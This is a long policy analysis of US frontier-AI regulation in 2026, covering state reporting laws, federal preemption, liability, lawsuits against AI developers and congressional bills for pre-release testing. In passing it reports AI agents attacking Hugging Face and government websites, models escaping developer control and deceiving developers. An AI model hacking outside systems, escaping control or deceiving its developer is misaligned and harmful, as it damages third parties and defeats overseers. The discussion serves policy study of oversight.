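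New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. They require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline doesn't help when an incident falls outside the definition. Removing the requirement that loss of control cause death or injury would fix most of the problem. A draft federal bill defines incidents without requiring actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the bill leaves out deception of the developer.

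California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A state can thus demand a company's records after an incident even when the company had no duty to report it.

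No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. That is weak evidence that companies have complied, because the state keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

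### Three similar laws or a patchwork?

Opponents of state regulation argue that developers will have to follow a different set of rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's act as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Two other law firms reached nearly the opposite conclusion: Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework".

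The texts of the laws support the second view. Their definitions of frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk are almost identical, as are their ten-item lists of what a framework must cover. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. A developer can use one framework and one release report everywhere, follow the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and hire an auditor for Illinois. It then needs little more than the registration forms for New York and Illinois.

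The audit is the only difference between the state laws that is likely to cost much. It would cost the same if Illinois were the only state with a law, so the expense comes from regulation itself rather than from having three different regulators.

The patchwork argument is stronger for AI laws in general, which Levi and colleagues were discussing. These include state laws on chatbots and the use of AI in hiring, which differ more than the frontier laws do. The frontier laws could also diverge, since New York's office can add reporting duties and three agencies may interpret the same definition differently. A single missed report could also lead to three fines. These are good reasons for the states to coordinate, but they do not show that the current laws conflict.

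The laws also let states reduce duplication with federal rules without repealing their own laws or having Congress override them. California and New York can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state rule if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois can accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute includes equivalent audits.

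### The executive order against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. On 11 December, before most state laws on frontier models existed, President Trump signed an executive order to restrict state AI regulation without Congress. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

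The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Under the order, states with those laws could lose some federal broadband money.

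Only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can displace a state law. An executive order cannot, so the order's effect depends on lawsuits and on how much states fear losing money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois later passed its own law with the order still in force. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act, but the department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026.

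The administration may have had other priorities, or it may have doubted that it would win in court. It may also expect Congress to act, since draft federal legislation would suspend state laws on model development for three years. No court has yet ruled on a federal challenge to these laws, and New York's duties and most of Illinois's have not yet taken effect.

### What the Constitution might allow

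The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. The frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike. They affect models built and sold elsewhere, but that alone is unlikely to make them invalid. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

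Courts can still strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Publishing a report that large developers mostly publish anyway is a light burden. A rule that let California block a release would impose a much heavier one. A company could in principle release the model everywhere except California, but if it had as much trouble identifying Californians as Anthropic had identifying foreigners, one state's decision could delay the model for the whole country.

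The First Amendment is a more serious problem for the existing laws because it limits a government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow a state to require plain factual statements about a product, but they are more suspicious when a company has to give its opinion on a contested subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

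A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is that sort of opinion. The states have a good reply, which is that their laws mostly require a company to describe its own tests and procedures and let it decide what those should be. This makes the laws weaker as safety rules but easier to defend in court. A law that dictated how a company must describe its models' dangers would be harder to defend.

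Requiring official approval before release would raise a free-speech objection, because courts are very reluctant to let governments demand permission before something is published. Courts have protected software source code as speech in some cases, but it is unsettled whether that protection covers a model's weights, which no person wrote and nobody can read as text. A federal approval system would face the same objection but not the commerce objection, because Congress, unlike the states, has the power to regulate interstate commerce.

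### What a state would need to test models itself

Even a state with clear legal authority would struggle to review a frontier model today. California's incident reports go to an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's go to the department that supervises banks and insurers. To test a model, either agency would need very different staff and secure computers to run it without its safeguards.

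States could probably pay for testing by charging large developers. If five developers equally split the cost of a state office with the same $10 million annual budget as CAISI, each would pay $2 million a year. New York and Illinois already charge large developers to cover the cost of administering their laws, although neither law currently provides for testing.

Hiring people who can evaluate models would be harder, because AI companies recruit them too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. One of the report's contributors has joined California's emergency office, but another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

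Even with enough money and staff, a state laboratory would depend on federal experts to test for nuclear risks, and for some biological and chemical ones, because those tests require classified knowledge. These experts work for an administration that opposes state regulation. The laboratory could test for deception, weak safeguards and many cyber skills without classified knowledge.

States could instead rely on private auditors they approve. Virginia considered licensing independent verification organisations in 2026, but the law it passed only requires a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Licensing would let a state set standards for auditors' skills and independence without hiring a full team of testers. For the audits to serve as a review before release, the state would also have to require developers to give auditors the model and wait for their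 findings, which none of the three states does.

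## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

Even where no law requires a review, developers have a reason to test thoroughly because they may have to compensate people they harm. In 2026, Florida's attorney general and a group of nonprofits also asked judges to prevent harm by stopping companies from developing new models.

### How the risk of paying encourages testing

In most injury cases, the victim has to show that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. If most frontier developers tested whether their models attack outside systems, a developer that skipped the test would have trouble defending itself. The standard can rise as testing improves, without new legislation. Some claims over defective products use strict liability instead, under which even a careful company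 may have to pay.

Suppose that extra testing costs c and lowers the probability of a harm L from p₀ to p₁. The chance that victims sue and win is q, and the most the company can pay is A. A company that cares only about money runs the tests if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm and what the company can pay. For society, the tests are worth running if c < (p₀ − p₁) × L. The table uses invented figures for a company that can pay at most $200 billion.

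| Harm | Testing lowers the risk | Gain to society | Gain to the company if it is sure to pay | Gain to the company if q is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | From 20% to 10% | $100 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | From 0.02% to 0.01% | $100 million | $20 million | $5 million |

If the tests cost $50 million, society gains from them in both rows. The company gains only when the harm is $1 billion and the company is sure to pay for it. Negligence law somewhat strengthens the company's incentive to test, because good tests also help it defend itself and so lower q.

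However, tests also create evidence. A record showing that a company knew of a danger and released the model anyway can lead to punitive damages, so its lawyers may prefer that staff don't test for dangers. Failing to test can be negligent, but the victim then has to show what a proper test would have found.

### When liability fails

In the trillion-dollar row, the harm is larger than a company can pay for. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion doesn't solve this, because much of it reflects expected profits that a disaster could wipe out. The problem is worse with a small developer that publishes a dangerous open-weight model, because the developer may have almost no assets to lose.

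Proving that a model caused harm is easiest when the developer's own agents do the damage, as in the Hugging Face attack, and much harder when a criminal uses the model. Anthropic found that weaker models could write the same exploit code as Fable, and a developer could cite such a finding in court to argue that its model had made no difference.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A victim's widow is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She has to connect the chatbot's answers to the gunman's decision to kill, and she disputes that the First Amendment protects OpenAI.

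Some victims have no useful claim. American courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses if they had no contract with the defendant, such as a shop that loses sales when an attack takes down a payment network. Customers may have accepted contracts that limit what they can recover. If millions of people each lose a few dollars, hardly any will hire a lawyer. If a dangerous release hurts nobody, there is usually nothing to compensate.

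Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed awarding punitive damages in cases of smaller harm where the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable disaster. This would make companies pay for some of the risk beforehand, since they might be unable to pay after a disaster. But a jury would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, which frontier developers and their evaluators themselves struggle to do.

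### What insurers cover and what they test

Insurers can add to the incentive by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them, but only if they can estimate the risk and afford the loss. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

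Insurers have been limiting their exposure to ordinary AI losses too. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm from generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for some of its policies, including those that protect company directors. Older policies often don't mention AI, so a company and its insurer can disagree about whether the policy covers AI losses.

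Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla offers cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when a system performs worse than expected. Both assess a system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, links its insurance for AI agents to a standard that calls for outside tests at least every three months.

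Some insurers require testing, but mainly from businesses that sell or use AI products. The tests check for errors such as false answers or leaked data, which happen often enough for insurers to price the risk. No insurer appears to have announced that it will cover a frontier developer only if the developer passes tests for catastrophic risks before each release.

Nuclear power has a partial solution to harm that is too large to insure. Federal law requires the operators of large reactors to buy private insurance and to share the cost of any accident that exceeds that coverage, up to a total of about $16 billion, and it limits their liability beyond that. Insurers inspect the plants for hazards because they would have to pay for an accident. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's testing, but the public would still bear the largest losses.

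### Florida asks for a halt at OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists legal grounds including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state wants damages, plus penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, far more than the fines in the state frontier laws.

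On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Florida also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety.

In its motion to halt ChatGPT development, Florida cites the attack on Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites. The state also notes that OpenAI's own leaders had called for limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

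To get a temporary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. The hacking incidents help to show such harm. Showing that Florida is likely to win is harder, because much of the June case concerns what OpenAI said about ChatGPT and how the chatbot treats users. Even proof that OpenAI misled parents wouldn't necessarily justify letting a judge control the training of a model that nobody has used yet. The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and which safeguards are good enough.

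The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. Reuters also quoted OpenAI as saying it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. The motion probably did not cause the pause, which Walker and Lotz described as already announced on the day Uthmeier filed.

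### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This goes further than Florida's request, which would let OpenAI continue with independent safeguards. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

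The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce many other laws. As Bot Mutiny summarises the complaint, it calls five practices unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
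4. deploying systems that hack other organisations' computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The claim about hacking looks strongest, because unauthorised access to a computer is already illegal and several incidents are well documented. The companies can respond that they didn't intend the attacks, which matters under many computer-crime laws. No statute clearly forbids the first two practices, and California's frontier AI law lets companies build very capable models if they publish how they manage the risks. A judge could conclude that the legislature has already chosen disclosure over a ban. California courts can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy.

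The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. California judges held paint makers responsible for lead in old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the plaintiffs, as private parties, will also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to respond to the practice, which could help groups that have diverted staff to AI incidents. The plaintiffs can't collect damages under this law, but they want an injunction. No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December.

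### Enforcement after the fact

Most official action in 2026 has concerned harm that had already happened. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws in the Hugging Face incident, and asked it to preserve its records. Alabama announced a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, and California brought its own case in November.

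The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has been investigating AI companies since the summer. On 14 October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. Axios later reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

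The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gets its authority from a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something important, such as how it tested a model. The ban on deception doesn't require a company to test, so a cautious company might publish less about its testing. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. Releasing a dangerous model without testing it could be unfair, but the FTC would have to prove the injury.

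The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first violation of this ban. It can negotiate a settlement that lasts 20 years and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the settlement's terms. Its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to test any similar system before using it. A settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could likewise require outside tests before release, but it would bind only the company that agreed to it.

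### Judges as safety reviewers

Liability doesn't delay a company that has tested its model well. The company chooses its own tests and release date, and pays only if something goes wrong and a plaintiff wins. It can also adapt its tests to a new kind of model without waiting for a regulator to update a rule.

An injunction is different because it can stop a careful company along with a careless one. Florida's order would restrict OpenAI but not its rivals. The nonprofits' order would cover five companies but leave out other American developers and Chinese ones. However, both orders could apply to models that a company uses only internally.

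Courts are slow compared with AI development. Florida and OpenAI spent about three and a half months arguing over which court should hear their case before a federal judge returned it to state court, Dickerson reported in mid-September (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in that time. Judges can grant emergency orders within days, but they are least likely to do so when the evidence is technical and disputed.

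A trial judge has no team that can run a model without its safeguards and search for hidden behaviour. Each side hires its own experts, who may disagree. The judge can appoint a neutral expert, but would have to find one who understands frontier models and has no ties to the companies. Few people qualify, and auditors recruit from the same small group. Two judges could also reach opposite conclusions from similar tests.

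In discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, plaintiffs can demand internal emails, test results and records of decisions to overrule staff, a strong power that most reviewers lack. Some of this evidence may become public, whereas the federal review's results stay secret. Investors may also react before any judgment. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, argues that an injunction changing how ChatGPT works would directly affect a product that OpenAI hoped investors would value at up to $1 trillion.

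Lawsuits can also discourage caution. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports an antitrust suit accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. A developer that delays a model on its own doesn't face this risk. But developers that want to delay together until their models pass the same tests would be safer following a legal requirement than a private agreement.

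## Bills in Congress for a binding review

Only Congress could require every American developer to submit its models for testing before release. No proposal for such a law appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire then.

The proposals differ most in what happens when a model does badly in testing. Some rely on the developer publishing its results. Others would require the developer to give the model to government testers but let it ignore their advice. The strictest would let officials stop a release, or would ban some models regardless of their test results.

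| Proposal | Who examines the model | What follows a bad result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June) | The developer and a licensed private auditor | Disclosure, with no clear duty to follow the auditor's advice | Still a draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | The developer and private auditors | Disclosure; the commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Introduced; no vote known |
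| Secure AI Development Act (Warner, July) | The NSA, from at least 21 days before release | Advice the developer may ignore | Introduced; no vote known |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Government testers, from 45 days before release | Not an approval requirement, as far as is known | Stopped by an objection on 29 September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (Senate) | Still in dispute in September | Officials could block the release | No public text known |
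| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September) | A new federal department would oversee AI | A ban on superintelligence and its "precursors" | Introduced; not law |

Sponsors who run out of time sometimes add their bill to the defense authorisation that Congress passes every year. An early December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a forestry act and a water-resources act. None of its nine divisions is about AI. The last, "Other Matters", could contain smaller provisions, but no review requirement is known to be among them.

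Some senators wanted to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Depending on its wording, the exemption could protect companies that agree with each other to delay their models, but it would not require anyone to test them.

### Disclosure with an emergency brake

For frontier models, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act relies on published safety frameworks, reports at release, incident reports and licensed auditors. A violation could cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

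The draft is weakest when an auditor finds a serious problem. Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that CAISI could punish a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and shared its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. He wants Congress to write a duty to act on them into the statute, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that infer the power to impose such duties from general wording.

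On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The House text also counts losing control of a model as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill would therefore probably have required developers to report the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not cover.

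The bill's main addition is a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. It works in three steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.
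2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making new findings. The secretary must publish it, with redactions where necessary, and the developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

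Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison. An order could cover internal use and development as well as release. Unless it stated otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a close copy.

Until the final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a judge reviewing it. But the company would have had a right to a hearing and to see the evidence, and congressional committees would have received the order within three days.

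The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out much of what happened in June, but it might not rule out all of it, because officials could still restrict a model for other reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could try the same argument under export law.

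The emergency power also depends on someone noticing the danger. Government testers would have no right to examine a model before release, so the secretary would have to rely on auditors, incident reports and the developer's own summaries of risks from internal use.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models and asked for a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). That vote does not appear to have taken place.

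### Tests that a developer may ignore

The Secure AI Development Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights, and details of how it runs, at least 21 days before release. The fine for failing to do so would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

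The NSA could not block the model's release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* quotes the bill as saying that the agency's director would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The bill would make Executive Order 14409's voluntary window mandatory, but a bad result would still have no legal consequence. The bill also requires more access than many tests need, since testers can measure a great deal by using a model on the developer's own servers. Giving the NSA a copy of the weights would create another copy that an intruder could steal.

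Warner's later AI Safety Board bill would give the government access to models starting 45 days before release. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected on 29 September. By then Cruz was helping to negotiate a different bill, which might give officials more power than Warner's July bill would.

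OpenAI had proposed compulsory testing without a veto seven weeks before Warner introduced the July bill. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, would work like this:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it money, faster hiring, and access to classified computers and to experts from other agencies.
2. Once CAISI has enough capacity, developers of the most capable models must let it test them before public release. CAISI examines each model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains.
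3. CAISI recommends changes but cannot approve or block the release.
4. The developer decides, then publishes what CAISI found and how it responded.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set in law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

The publication duty would improve on the present system, in which only the government and the developer see CAISI's findings. A company could still release a model against CAISI's advice, but customers, insurers and courts would know that it had. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that used a missed deadline to avoid CAISI's test could therefore lose government business, unless another evaluation was recognised.

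Eight days later, Anthropic instead proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests.

### When the testers run out of time

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same title, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It argues that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI's staff can keep up. If CAISI is overloaded, the developer can legally release an untested model. The rule is therefore weakest when many powerful models arrive at once.

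A simple calculation shows how much spare capacity CAISI would need. Suppose developers submit two models a month on average, at random times, and CAISI must finish each one in the month it arrives. The chance that k models arrive in a given month is then e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k! (a Poisson distribution), which gives these results:

| Tests CAISI can finish in a month | Months in which at least one model goes untested | Share of models released untested |
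|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 57% |
| 2 | 32% | 27% |
| 3 | 14% | 11% |
| 4 | 5% | 4% |

CAISI has in the past completed roughly two evaluations a month. If models arrived at random at that average rate, an agency with just enough staff for an average month would miss more than a quarter of them, because spare capacity in quiet months could not be used in busy ones. It would need about twice that capacity to miss only one in 25. Real submissions would probably be more clustered, since rivals often launch in response to one another. CAISI could reduce the harm from missed evaluations by testing the most worrying models first, but a developer that expected a bad report would have a reason to submit its model when the testers were busiest.

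The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. At the earlier estimate of $400,000 per evaluation, that would pay for 250 a year, about ten times the number in the two-a-month example. Khan doubts that money for computing is the main limit. CAISI has to recruit people whom AI companies can pay more and build secure facilities. It would also have to license auditors and write rules. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department similar duties but does not authorise any such sum.

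Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. The history of American drug law supports changing the default. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless officials intervened. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required approval before sale. Under OpenAI's plan, a CAISI reviewer with similar doubts could not extend the deadline.

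An understaffed agency could keep asking for extensions. Allowing it a single extension of fixed length, with written reasons, would give the testers more time without letting them hold a model indefinitely. The developer would still make the final decision.

### The trade over state laws

The House proposals, OpenAI's plan and the Senate draft would all override some state laws in return for new federal duties. Bullock thinks the Great American AI Act contains the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but he also thinks passing it as written would do more harm than good.

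One argument for its federal rules is that they could do things states cannot easily do. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but its law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write detailed ones, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. CAISI could set minimum standards for auditors and take away their licences. The Commerce Department could also demand better safety frameworks than California does. Bullock calls xAI's framework "barebones", yet it satisfies California's law. Bullock adds that the country may need serious AI regulation within ten years, possibly within two, and that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months.

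However, the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would leave in place laws on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists California's law on training-data summaries and part of its watermarking law among those the draft would preempt.

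Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that states had no power to. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

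The greater loss would be laws that states have not written yet, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI safety laws. The draft could keep the rules of 2026 in place until 2029 while models became more dangerous and Congress did nothing further. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents in exchange for state rules on the same subjects.

Supporters of one national rule say consistent standards would help innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

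The three existing frontier laws are nearly identical, so replacing them with a national rule would save developers little. A national rule would matter more if states began requiring their own approvals, but so far they have not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That makes a costly patchwork of state laws less likely, but it also makes Bullock's hope that states would go much further if Congress left them alone less realistic.

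The FRONTIER Act comes close to the exchange Bullock wanted. It would override state rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It would expressly protect state laws on children's safety and let state attorneys general enforce many of the federal duties. But its preemption clause has no expiry date. The bill would also stop states from requiring outside certification before release, and it creates no federal approval in its place.

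Khan's warning applies here too. If Congress displaces state laws before the federal system works, neither will protect anyone in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, but sets no delay for preemption. California's requirement could therefore lapse a year before the federal one began. The preemption clause covers only state laws that impose "new" obligations, which a court might read as sparing laws already in force. That reading would close the gap, but developers would not get their single national rule. Congress could avoid the problem by starting preemption on the day the federal duties apply.

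### Proposals to block or ban models

In September, Cruz was working on a Senate bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled who would test the models.

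People following the talks told Gold that this was the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). That chance now looks small. Democrats did very well in the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to scrutinize AI companies more next year (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Democratic negotiators may therefore prefer to wait for the new Congress.

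A power to block a model is weaker than a requirement to get approval. If officials never reach a decision, the developer can release the model unless approval is required. The Senate bill would therefore share the staffing problem in OpenAI's plan unless it also made developers wait for the tests.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for certification of new models, which would come closer to an approval requirement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pausing advanced development and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. If the list of traits is that broad, the bill would forbid models that a review might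 have found safe. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### Should officials have the final say?

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should determine whether a frontier model is safe to release, as it has long done for other products that affect Americans' health and safety. Disclosure and lawsuits may be enough for harms that a company can repair or pay for, but as Khan notes, they cannot undo a catastrophe.

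A veto changes the outcome only when officials would block a model that the developer would release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a veto would have added nothing. In the earlier example with invented figures, the company gained by releasing any model with a chance of catastrophe below 2%, but society gained only if the chance was below 0.2%. A veto would be useful for models with a risk between 0.2% and 2%. However, current tests cannot reliably distinguish between those two levels of risk, so officials would also have to rely on judgement.

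Officials would do a different kind of harm if they blocked safe models. Suppose that 2 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, officials who blocked every flagged model would stop 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous models could kill thousands of people, but it wouldn't be if the tests mostly caught flaws that the developer could fix after release. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but might never notice that they had delayed a useful model.

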